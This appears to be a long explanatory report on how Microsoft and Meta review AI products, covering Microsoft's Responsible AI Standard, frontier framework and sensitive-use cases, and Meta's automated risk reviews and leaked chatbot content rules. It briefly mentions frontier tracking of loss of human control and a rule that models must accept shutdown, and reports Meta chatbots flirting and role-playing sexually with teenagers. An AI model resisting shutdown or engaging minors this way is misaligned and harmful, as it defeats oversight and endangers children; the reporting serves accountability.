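The public learned of Google's ethics review of its drone bid only through a leak. Microsoft, by contrast, has published a report on its AI reviews every year since 2024, describing who carries them out, which rules apply and how many take place. The reports are detailed enough for readers to follow a product from design to release, but they contain much less about how often reviewers stop a product. The best evidence on that is a handful of decisions Microsoft made between 2019 and 2025.

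### The people who run it

The Office of Responsible AI, headed by Chief Responsible AI Officer Natasha Crampton, is Microsoft's central team. It develops the rules, advises product teams on what the law requires, and runs the reviews of the most sensitive projects.

The Responsible AI Council, under Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, oversees the programme. Its other members are corporate vice presidents from every part of the business, including engineering and sales, and each is accountable for whether their group follows the rules. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the roles below them. A division lead runs the work in each group and keeps the vice president informed. Division leads rely on "champions" inside the product groups, who help colleagues apply the rules. The champion role dates from 2020. The board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee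 gets regular progress reports and gives guidance.

Suppose engineers on Microsoft's email program propose a feature that predicts which employees are about to resign. A champion in the group should notice that a wrong prediction could keep someone from being promoted, and send the proposal to the Office of Responsible AI. The office might require the engineers to limit who sees the predictions, or advise against building the feature at all. If the product's managers objected, the division lead could take the dispute to the vice president, who could take it to the council. Microsoft explains who oversees this work more clearly than it explains whose view would prevail in such a dispute.

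Most of the people in this chain also have a commercial job. A vice president who runs a product group can change its schedule, which a central adviser often can't, but also benefits when the product launches on time. Scott has a similar conflict at the top of the council, since he is both chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI. The AI Red Team is more independent because it works outside the product teams. It tests the products that Microsoft considers high-risk, while product teams usually test the rest themselves.

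### From the first Standard to the 2026 redesign

Microsoft wrote the first version of its Responsible AI Standard in 2019 and published a revised one in 2022. The company added requirements for generative AI in 2023, then separate guidance on newer features such as AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and chatbots that remember past conversations. By 2025, product teams had to work from a Standard published before ChatGPT's release and a growing set of supplements.

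More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped to rebuild the Responsible AI Standard, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). They also analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws, so that a team following the Standard would already meet much of what regulators might require.

The new Standard has a Developer Chapter for AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for customers. It also has a Deployer Chapter, which earlier versions lacked, for AI applications that Microsoft gets from other companies and uses itself or offers through its own websites and products. For example, the Deployer Chapter applies if Microsoft buys a chatbot from a startup to answer its employees' questions about pay.

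A team that buys a chatbot from a startup may know little about how it was trained, so the team has to study the startup's documentation, check whether Microsoft restricts that kind of use, and assess what could go wrong when employees rely on the answers. It must record any risk that remains after safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. It also needs a way to override or halt the system, and a plan for incidents. If the chatbot later gives hundreds of people wrong advice about their pensions, investigators can look up what the team knew and why it accepted the risk.

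The Developer Chapter has separate rules for models, for the platforms on which customers build their own AI, and for finished applications. Each set has core requirements, which always apply, and scenario requirements, which apply only in particular cases, such as frontier models, agents and emotionally sensitive conversations. The core requirements begin with an instruction to "know" the technology, which means working out whether any of its abilities or uses call for extra checks.

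For example, a program that sorts customer complaints by topic might have to meet only the core requirements. A chatbot that remembers its users and talks with them about their problems must also follow the new Sensitive Interactions Policy. Its developers have to use techniques to keep it from acting like a person, set boundaries that help users avoid becoming emotionally entangled with it, and give young users stronger protections.

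This design lets Microsoft add rules for a new risk without rewriting the whole Standard, but it also makes existing rules easier to loosen. Microsoft plans to update the requirements regularly, so anyone judging a product against the Standard will need to know which version applied when the product came out.

### The frontier framework

Microsoft has a separate policy for its most advanced models, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in February 2025. Like Amazon's, it followed from the commitments that AI companies made in 2024. Microsoft's own answers to the OECD questionnaire that Amazon also completed list three capabilities that the framework originally tracked:

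- Giving significant help to someone trying to develop and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Giving significant help to someone trying to carry out highly disruptive cyberattacks.
- Completing expert-level tasks without human help, including AI research.

Microsoft rates a model's risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical. It may deploy a model rated low or medium once appropriate safeguards are in place. A model rated high or critical gets further review and stronger safety and security measures before deployment. Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and deployment until it can.

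That promise is stronger than Amazon's, which covers only public release, not internal use of a dangerous model. The category for autonomous work is also broader than Amazon's threshold, which a model reaches only when it can fully automate research. But Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient, and it hasn't announced a pause under the framework.

An update in early 2026 clarified how Microsoft tracks harmful manipulation and loss of human control, two of the four risks named in the EU's code of practice. Microsoft says it made the update partly to align with new regulation and that its operational policy did not change. The update therefore mainly gave outsiders more information, including about red teaming and the use of outside evaluators. *Microsoft's New AI Rules Say Models Must Never Resist Human Shutdown* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company also drafted a "Humanist AI" code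 in September requiring its future models to accept human shutdown.

### How MAI-Image-2 reached release

Microsoft organises its work on each product around steps from a US government framework for AI risk. Staff *map* the risks by listing what could go wrong, *measure* how often it does, and *manage* the risks by adding safeguards. Reviewers then decide whether to *release* the product. Microsoft illustrates the process with MAI-Image-2, a model released in spring 2026 that generates pictures from written descriptions.

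In the mapping step, the developers chose to focus on explicit violence, nudity and child safety. They also filtered such material out of the training data, which made the model less likely to learn to depict it realistically.

The team's measurements built on its work for the previous model, MAI-Image-1. The team had first tested that model without filters and found that hostile prompts could produce some harmful pictures. It then turned on filters for both prompts and pictures and tested again. Testing in this order shows both what a model can do and how much the filters prevent. Amazon's cyber tests of Nova Premier did not clearly separate these two things.

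Reviewers manually checked more than 2,000 pictures generated by MAI-Image-2. They found a very small number that might be harmful, such as one of a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. In further testing, such pictures appeared only occasionally and in no clear pattern. The filters blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children.

A manual check of 2,000 pictures can't rule out a rare fault. If a fault appears in none of 2,000 randomly chosen pictures, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 670 (at the 95% confidence level). Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days at the height of its scandal, and at one in 670, that many images would include about 6,600 with the fault. The real rate for MAI-Image-2 is probably far lower, since Microsoft also used automated tests and the filters keep working after release, but the manual check can't show this.

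To manage the remaining risks, the team kept the earlier model's filters and added more wherever the new model was available. Foundry, the platform that lets other companies build MAI-Image-2 into their products, screens requests and pictures and is stricter about images of children. Bing Image Creator, Microsoft's own application, also instructs the model to be more cautious in doubtful cases and automatically checks each finished picture. Foundry needs its own filters because companies that use the model through it don't get Bing's.

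Assessment staff examined the test results and safeguards at each release checkpoint. This was much more careful than any review known to have preceded the launch of Grok's image editor. But in its account, Microsoft doesn't say who approved the release or what test result would have prevented it.

### What makes a use sensitive

Some products also need a Sensitive Use review by the Office of Responsible AI. A product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

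- Seriously affect a person's legal status or opportunities in life. A system that decides which patients get healthcare first would meet this test.
- Cause significant physical or psychological injury. A factory's safety alarm qualifies, because a worker could be hurt if it fails.
- Restrict or undermine human rights. Cameras that analyse crowds in a public square could discourage people from joining a protest.

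The criteria cover misuse and require only that serious harm could happen, so many useful and fairly safe products will qualify. The review is a way to find the dangerous ones, and qualifying for it does not mean that Microsoft thinks a product is harmful.

The reviewers include engineers, lawyers, social scientists and security specialists. A panel with expertise in subjects such as human rights and privacy helps with complex cases. The reviewers often set requirements that go beyond the Standard. Microsoft gives the example of Smart Impression, which drafts the summary at the end of a radiologist's report. The main danger was that it would mention something the radiologist had not found, or leave out the location of a problem. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team kept the feature off until a radiologist asked for it, and blocked drafts from being added to a patient's record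 until the radiologist had reviewed and approved them.

Other reviews shaped products before launch. Copilot Voice, which lets people talk to Microsoft's chatbot, might have learned to imitate a user's voice, so its developers added a check that blocks speech too different from the voices on offer. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. It also refuses to rate individual employees' performance. Microsoft initially limited Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, to some American adults because its user research had covered that group.

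These are real changes, and the reviewers were involved early enough to influence the design, but all four products still went on sale or into use. The examples show that Microsoft's reviewers can make a product safer, which is easier than persuading the company to drop one.

Microsoft also has a list of restricted uses, some of which it bans outright. It extended the list to cover practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits, such as social scoring, in which an organisation rates people by their behaviour and treats them accordingly. For some products, customers must apply for access and disclose what they plan to do, as Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* explains. One such product creates a synthetic copy of a person's voice and requires that person's consent. This procedure lets Microsoft refuse customers before they get the software,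 whereas Amazon's rules for police depend mostly on what customers do once they have it.

### The number Microsoft leaves out

The Sensitive Uses team has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. Over 450 of them arrived between July 2025 and June 2026, roughly twice the average annual rate of the earlier years. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents or other AI that works with some autonomy. Nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were for healthcare and the life sciences.

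The nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features that year averaged about ten per working day. Many may have been brief, and some may have ended in advice instead of a decision. The 2026 report describes them in one place as cases that teams submitted "to receive guidance from experts".

Microsoft describes the programme in its 2025 and 2026 reports without saying how many cases the reviewers refused, delayed or changed. Those numbers matter more than the total number of reviews. Two companies could both truthfully report 450 product reviews in a year even if one approved every product and asked for a few warning labels, while the other refused 10, delayed 40 by several months and made 200 teams change their designs. The total also tends to rise when a company launches more AI products, even if its reviewers become less demanding.

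A count of refusals would also be flawed, because engineers stop proposing an idea once they know that reviewers will reject it. A rule that works well may therefore produce no refusals. A company could also inflate its count of changed products by including small edits to the instructions. The most useful report would give all three numbers, describe the main changes, and say how often executives overruled the reviewers. Microsoft could do this without naming its customers, as Smith has already done when describing sales that the company refused.

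### Face recognition and emotion inference

Smith gave his best-known example in April 2019. A law enforcement agency in California had asked Microsoft to put face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras to scan faces "anytime they pulled anyone over". Microsoft refused. According to Claims Journal (2019), the company reasoned that the software had been trained mostly on pictures of white men, so officers would wrongly hold women and members of minorities more often than other people.

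At the same event, Smith said that Microsoft had also refused to let a city in another country use the software on cameras in public places. According to GeekWire, the company was willing to supply an American prison, so it was judging each use separately. A prison holds a limited number of people whose identities the staff already know, so a wrong match is probably easier to catch there than at the roadside.

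Internal review seems to have been the main influence on Microsoft's decision in the California case. In a 2023 report, Microsoft credited its Sensitive Uses process and said the review had also helped convince the company that face recognition needed new laws. Independent researchers contributed too, having published much of the evidence that such software made more mistakes with women and darker-skinned people. But no public campaign against the sale forced the decision. The main weakness of the evidence about the case is that it all comes from Microsoft, which has never named the agency, so outsiders can't check the story or find out how much the sale was worth.

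Outside pressure led Microsoft to stop selling face recognition to any American police department in June 2020. Smith announced the decision a day after Amazon's moratorium (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*).

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw a feature that was supposed to infer people's emotions from their faces. Crampton explained that experts did not agree on what emotions are, and that it was doubtful whether a facial expression means the same thing across countries and groups of people. The software could, for instance, classify a job applicant who frowns while concentrating as angry. Microsoft made the announcement as it published the revised Standard, which suggests that internal review led to this decision as well. Outside researchers had questioned the science for years, but no scandal over Microsoft's product explained the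 timing.

Withdrawing the feature is also better evidence of restraint than adding a safeguard would have been, because customers were already using the feature. The withdrawal probably cost Microsoft little money, though, since emotion inference was a small part of its business.

### The Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team worked with product designers to put the company's principles into practice. In 2020 the team had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Designers would read the principles and say, "I don't know how this applies", one former member told Platformer for its article *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The team invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help designers imagine how a product might hurt people.

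In October 2022 a reorganisation cut the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president of AI, told the team that Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were putting very high pressure on staff to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. One employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm Microsoft's products could do to society. Montgomery declined, but said the team was "evolving" and would not disappear. On 6 March 2023 he told the remaining members on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

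This decision came from executives trying to move faster than their competitors, not from internal review or outside pressure. Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it gained would bring in $2 billion a year. Scott, one of the two executives whose pressure Montgomery described, also helps lead the Responsible AI Council, so an employee who wanted to appeal against that pressure would have had to take the case to a body he helped run.

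Microsoft said that it had increased the number of people doing responsible AI work over the previous six years, and the Office of Responsible AI remained. Montgomery also had a reasonable argument for moving specialists into product teams, where they could influence a design from the start. Most of the people who left the team in October moved to other jobs at Microsoft. His argument is a better explanation for the reorganisation than for the final layoffs, which were part of a cut of 10,000 jobs across the company.

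The team had recently warned that Bing Image Creator could produce pictures almost impossible to tell from an artist's own when a prompt included only the artist's name and a medium, such as painting. In a memo, the team proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace where people who searched for an artist could buy the artist's work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in several test countries without doing either. Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool before launch to address the concerns in the memo.

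Both statements could be true, because Microsoft may have chosen weaker measures than the team wanted. The memo gave its authors no power to delay the launch. More than three years later, Microsoft's list of the main risks of MAI-Image-2 omits the imitation of artists. The company may deal with this risk elsewhere, since it has filters meant to limit copyright infringement. But the contents of such a list depend on who helps to write it, and the people who had pressed Microsoft about this risk were no longer there.

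### The Israeli military unit

Early in 2025, employees and journalists raised concerns about the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology in the Gaza war. The company reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to find out more. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud service, Azure, or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It did not name the firm or publish the report, and it did not directly answer several questions about how the military was using its products, according to Fortune.

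On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit this. Nine days later the company announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consultancy. Later that month, protesters occupied Smith's office.

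On 25 September, Microsoft disabled the unit's access to certain cloud storage and AI services but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's story, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

Outside pressure clearly led to this decision. Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting and said its sources had information Microsoft could not get, because the company does not read customers' data in this type of investigation. He did not mention the Sensitive Uses programme. The case might never have reached the programme, since it covers AI systems that Microsoft develops or deploys, and a customer can build a surveillance archive with ordinary cloud storage. The use would plainly have met the human rights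 criterion, but someone would still have had to submit it for review.

The investigators made progress without opening any of the recordings, by examining Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Their progress undermines Amazon's later reply that it had no "visibility" into what the Israeli military ran in its cloud. A cloud company may not know what is in a customer's files, but it knows how much storage and which AI services the customer buys, and where the data is stored. Its staff may also have discussed the project with the customer.

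It is less clear why the earlier review found nothing. The reviews had somewhat different aims, since investigators looked for evidence of harm to people in Gaza in the first and evidence of mass surveillance in the second. For the second, the Guardian had also told them roughly what to look for. Even so, Microsoft presumably had many of the same records in May, but it found the evidence in them only after a specific public accusation.

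Cutting off a military customer during a war was a serious step, and few technology companies have done anything similar, but it may not have stopped the surveillance. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, well before Microsoft acted. The Guardian's report, republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, cited intelligence sources who said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions.

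Pressure on Microsoft continued. In December 2025, its shareholders rejected a proposal for the company to assess how well its human rights checks worked. In May 2026, EFF, a digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish its findings. Soon afterwards, Microsoft was reported to have dismissed the head of its Israeli business.

Microsoft closed the investigation in June 2026 and promised to tighten its human rights controls for work with national security agencies (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*). The measures include stricter checks before it signs such deals and a review of how it oversees staff with security clearances in some countries outside the United States. Microsoft also urged employees to report concerns, anonymously if they wished (The National, 2026).

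The Decoder pointed out that Microsoft's closing report did not mention the departures at its Israeli business, and that nobody had examined what the stored data contained. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* describes the internal review as "attorney-directed". Companies can often keep work directed by lawyers confidential, so outsiders may never learn who at Microsoft knew about the project or when.

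Stricter checks before a sale should help when a customer's purpose is clear from the start. They would do less when an intelligence agency signs an ordinary storage contract and later uses it to store intercepted calls. To detect that kind of use, Microsoft would have to keep monitoring the records its investigators used in 2025, such as those showing a sudden rise in a military customer's purchases of storage and AI services.

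## Meta's risk reviews and its chatbot content rules

When Microsoft eliminated its Ethics and Society team, it kept a central office to review sensitive products. Meta broke up two specialist teams in 2022 and 2023 and has since automated much of its product review. A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order on how Meta handles people's data requires part of that review. In August 2025, Reuters revealed that the rules Meta had written for its chatbots allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

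### Two specialist teams

Margaret Stewart, a vice president, set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018, when Meta was still called Facebook. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) describes a team of about two dozen people, including engineers and ethics experts, who looked for ways the company's products might harm society. They consulted academics, users and outside privacy specialists. Stewart praised their work in a 2021 blog post, and Meta disbanded the team about a year later.

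Meta said it remained committed to the team's aims and would move most of its members to other jobs. The timing suggests saving money was a large part of the reason. In July 2022 Meta had reported its first fall in revenue as a public company, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had said teams would shrink.

Meta's Responsible AI team, formed in 2019, looked for problems such as bias in the company's models. It reportedly had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other groups before it could act on an idea. Meta first moved the team from its central AI division to Social Impact, a group that makes tools for nonprofits, and moved the division's other AI teams out too. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, said the old structure had made it hard to turn research into marketable products, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*.

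In November 2023 Meta split up what remained of its Responsible AI team, after laying off some members earlier that year (TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*). Most of the staff joined the generative AI product group and others went to AI infrastructure. Computing's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team* reports that Meta wanted them closer to product development. Meta spokesman Jon Carvill said they would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*.

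Moving these people closer to the products was a reasonable aim, especially since Meta had previously placed them in a group serving nonprofits. But the move ended their independence from the product managers.

### The order that requires privacy review

Meta could dissolve both teams because nothing obliged it to keep them, but an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires it to keep its privacy review. The company settled with the FTC in 2012 over its handling of users' data. In 2019 the commission accused it of breaking that settlement, for example by misleading people about how much control they had over their data. Meta agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, which the commission issued in April 2020.

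The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires a privacy review before Meta introduces any new or modified product, service or practice that uses people's data. The review must assess the risks, the safeguards, and whether users get enough notice and, where necessary, a chance to consent. Meta must record the outcome, which can be approval, approval with conditions, or rejection.

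Riskier products need a fuller report, called a Privacy Review Statement. These products include completely new ones, those aimed at minors, and those that use health, financial or biometric information. If Instagram's engineers wanted to estimate users' moods from their selfies, they would have to describe what the feature collects, how long Meta keeps it and how users find out. They would also have to list any known safeguards Meta rejected, such as doing the analysis on the user's own phone, and explain why. This leaves a record of choices Meta might later have to defend.

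Zuckerberg and an independent outside assessor receive these statements every quarter, and the FTC can ask for them. The assessor examines the whole privacy programme every two years, for 20 years, and may not rely mainly on what managers say. A board committee of independent directors meets the assessor each quarter, partly without management. Meta needs the approval of a majority of that committee to remove its chief privacy officer for product, Michel Protti. Zuckerberg must certify that the company complies, which exposes him personally to civil and criminal penalties, as the FTC explains in its summary of the order.

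These are stronger checks than most internal frameworks have, but they leave the main decision to Meta. The company has to identify a risk and document its response, and can then launch the product anyway. The privacy review rules don't require a human reviewer, and because they concern information about users, they don't cover most of what a chatbot says to users.

### How the reviews work in practice

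Meta reviews an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month, according to its *Privacy Progress Update*. Privacy specialists from different parts of the company assess each project and decide what has to change before launch. If the product team disagrees, the dispute goes to senior product and policy managers and ultimately to Zuckerberg. A later technical check verifies that the engineers have built the safeguards they agreed to.

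Meta is therefore clearer than Microsoft about who makes the final decision. Zuckerberg is not a neutral judge, since few people have more to gain from a successful launch. His personal certification to the FTC gives him a reason to be cautious, at least when a launch might violate the order.

Facebook's *Sharing Progress on Our Privacy Work* (2020) reports that in 2020 the reviews delayed a grant programme for small businesses in Europe until staff had confirmed the safeguards for the data involved. Delaying a grant programme costs a company little revenue, however, so this is weak evidence that the reviews would delay a profitable feature.

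Protiviti, the consultancy that did the first outside assessment, found "meaningful progress" but also gaps and weaknesses that would take substantial further work. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* quotes a copy of the report so heavily redacted that readers can't tell what evidence Protiviti examined. Facebook's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) listed areas for improvement, including making the privacy organisation more effective as an independent check.

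In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking its promises again. It alleged that the company had let outside developers access users' data and had misled parents about how much control they had over their children's conversations in the Messenger Kids app. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that Meta faced a possible ban on launching new social media products without an independent review. Such a ban would have ended the company's freedom to overrule its own reviewers. Meta went to court to stop the commission from reopening the case, and the dispute was still going on in April 2026, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026).

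### The plan to automate most reviews

Until 2025, people carried out nearly all of Meta's privacy reviews and "integrity" reviews, the latter of which looked at whether a product might spread violent or false content. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for NPR that internal documents set out a plan to automate up to 90% of all risk assessments.

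Under the new procedure, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an "instant decision" that identifies the risks and lists what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met those requirements. Human review is no longer the default, but the team can choose it if the project involves new risks or the team wants more feedback. Microsoft also uses a questionnaire, but it sends sensitive uses to a central office.

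From the questionnaire, such a system could detect that the mood feature uses sensitive data, and require consent and a date for deleting the results. It would do this every time, while a tired reviewer might forget. But an experienced reviewer might also ask whether advertisers could use the feature to show diet products to unhappy teenagers. The system would probably miss that danger unless someone had written a rule about it or the team had mentioned it.

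Current and former employees raised similar objections. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and that Meta does not mainly judge them on privacy. Meta does judge product teams on how fast they launch. Krieger also said that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. A former executive expected that more products would launch faster, with less opposition, and cause more harm as a result. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, argued that a reviewer has to understand both a product's technical structure and the society in which people will use it.

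Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, called NPR's account a mischaracterisation. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said in a discussion reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said that people write down decisions in advance, such as when a product must delete data, that software then applies them, and that anything the system flags or can't handle goes to a human.

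Sherman nevertheless confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, and the disagreement is largely about what counts as making a decision. If people write a general rule and software applies it to the mood feature, people have decided the policy, but nobody may have thought about that feature. The employees worried that people would stop considering each feature individually. It is also hard to be sure the automated decisions are low-risk, because the system will cover AI governance and youth protection. A change to a teenager's account may look routine until someone works out how an abuser could use it.

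Meta reviews so many features that even rare mistakes matter. If it automated 90% of its 1,400 monthly privacy reviews, software would handle 1,260 and people 140. If the software missed a serious problem in one case out of 200, about six flawed features a month would pass the first check, and Meta's audits would have to find them. Human reviewers make mistakes too, so the fair test is whether the new system makes fewer. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought a company that wanted both speed and quality would have to use more AI, with people checking it.

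Users in the European Union may notice less of a change. An internal announcement said Meta's headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions about products and data in the EU. Allyn and Bond point to the EU's stricter rules for platforms, including the Digital Services Act. This suggests that regulation protected human reviewers more than the company's own principles did.

### Job cuts and the new Risk Review

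In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. Most of those affected reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to New York Times reporting in The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Protti told employees that replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more consistent, automated process had produced more accurate results, so the company needed fewer people in some roles.

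Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* says the affected teams seem to have been the ones responsible for complying with the FTC's order. It argues that AI was probably not the main cause, because Meta hired heavily in the early 2020s and may have outgrown some manual work. That is plausible, but the cuts removed people who could have checked the automated decisions. They also came less than five months after Meta assured the public that human expertise would remain.

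By March 2026, Meta was merging its privacy review into a wider Risk Review programme that also covered safety, security and legal requirements. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) describes a system that fills in forms, finds the relevant legal requirements and scans product proposals and code for problems. In most cases AI does "a first pass" and experts check the results for accuracy. Protti wants manual processes to be a fallback rather than the default.

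Warning engineers while they are still writing code is an advantage. Protti also says the system has identified risks earlier and applied safeguards more consistently, but he gives no error rates and does not say how often experts overrule the software. Under the FTC's order, the outside assessor must judge the effectiveness of any safeguard that Meta revises, which should include the automated reviews. If the assessor's report has as many redactions as the first one, the public will learn little from it.

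### What the chatbot rules allowed

Automated review depends on good written rules, and Meta's rules for its chatbots were badly wrong about children. The internal document, called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. It told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's AI products. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carries the Reuters investigation, which quotes rules on many subjects:

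| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with children | "Romantic or sensual" talk, and praise for a child's attractiveness | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Hate speech in general |
| False information | An invented claim about a living person's health, with a note that it is untrue | The same claim without the note |
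| Violent pictures | A boy punching a girl | A realistic picture of one girl impaling another |
| Professional advice | General information | Definitive medical, legal or financial advice |

One example allowed a chatbot to admire the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The document also prohibited describing sexual actions to a child during role play, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. The rules were therefore written with children in mind, but they limited how sexual a chatbot could be with a child, when the sensible rule was to ban flirting with children altogether. The ban on describing a child as sexually desirable, as Reuters quoted it, did not mention teenagers aged 13 or over.

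Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters sent questions in August 2025, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said such conversations should never have been allowed. He also said the company had not revised some other passages Reuters had asked about. Meta declined to show Reuters the new version.

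Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, was puzzled that Meta would let its own product generate some of this material, such as the paragraph on race. When a user posts something offensive, a platform has to weigh that person's freedom to speak. A chatbot has no comparable claim, so Meta could have set stricter limits for the chatbot than for its users.

### How bad rules passed review

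Meta staff whose job included preventing harm approved the rules that permitted it, so giving them more power to stop a launch would not have helped. At X, by contrast, safety staff reportedly warned managers about Grok's image tools before people used them to make large numbers of sexualised pictures.

What each department checked is not public. The lawyers may have considered only whether the rules were legal, and the engineers only whether they could train a model to follow them. Each could then have assumed that someone else had judged whether the content was right. But this doesn't easily explain the chief ethicist's approval, since making that judgement seems to be the purpose of the job.

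If Meta's policies already banned sexualised role play between adults and children, as Stone said, the standards contradicted them. A contractor grading thousands of answers will probably follow a worked example marked "acceptable" rather than a general ban elsewhere. Detailed rules are easier to apply, but they leave more room for serious mistakes, which people then repeat in good faith. Automated review has the same weakness, because software also applies mistaken rules consistently.

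Some evidence suggests that the chatbots behaved as the document allowed. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that they flirted and engaged in sexual role play with teenagers, and Fast Company had found sexually suggestive chatbots that resembled children. Stone said Meta's enforcement had been inconsistent, so some of these conversations may have broken its rules.

Meta removed the rules allowing its chatbot to say romantic things to children only after a reporter asked about them, even though they had gone through four sets of approvals. This is a strong argument for publishing such standards, or at least the parts about children. Companies usually keep these rules secret so that abusers can't exploit them, but that reason hardly applies to a list of romantic things that a company's own chatbot may say to a child.

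Meta later added rules for teenagers' use of its chatbots. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses technology for families, found that in practice Meta AI's safety systems regularly failed when teenagers were in crisis and missed clear signs of self-harm. It concluded that nobody under 18 should use the product.

### What the Oversight Board can decide

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to hear appeals against its moderation decisions, has little power over AI products. It can overrule the company on individual posts, and Meta has promised to comply. It can also recommend policy changes, which Meta can reject. If a user posts a picture that Meta's AI generated, the Board can order the company to remove or restore the post. It can't make Meta retrain the model, rewrite the chatbot standards or delay a launch, and a teenager's private conversation with a chatbot would not normally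 come before it. The Board can still criticise the company. Its *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* called Meta's use of more advanced AI in moderation promising, partly because AI can spare human reviewers from the worst material, but said the change carried risks and required more data and assessment.

### Lawsuits and settlements

Senator Edward Markey, who had first written to Zuckerberg about Meta's chatbots in September 2023, quickly wrote again when the chatbot rules became public. His letter cited a survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion. He said Meta's failure to revise the rules until Reuters exposed them showed "no regard for child safety". That overstates the evidence, since Meta did ban some sexual content, but he was right that the company's own reviewers had not corrected the rules.

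Much larger penalties followed in 2026 over Meta's social media services. In August a court in New Mexico ruled against Meta. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, hoped the ruling would be a step towards addressing how large technology companies can harm children, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Later that month Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The deal settled 47 states' claims and ended a California trial over teenagers' addiction to social media, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A separate agreement in Texas could bring the total to about $18 billion, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

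The multistate payment is more than three times the FTC's 2019 penalty and about a tenth of Meta's 2024 revenue. That gives the company a strong reason to take risks to children more seriously. But the trial was about social media addiction, so the settlement doesn't show that Meta has faced consequences for the chatbot rules. The changes it requires to Facebook and Instagram also don't provide an outside check on what the chatbots may say.

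### The review before Muse

On 8 September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent that can act for its users in other services. It is for people aged 18 and over, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). A separate system called Sentinel checks each action Muse proposes and allows it, blocks it or asks the user for approval. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can limit permission to a particular task, transaction or period of time. Executives knew that people who get too many approval requests start accepting them without reading, so Muse can carry out less risky tasks that the user has already authorised without asking again.

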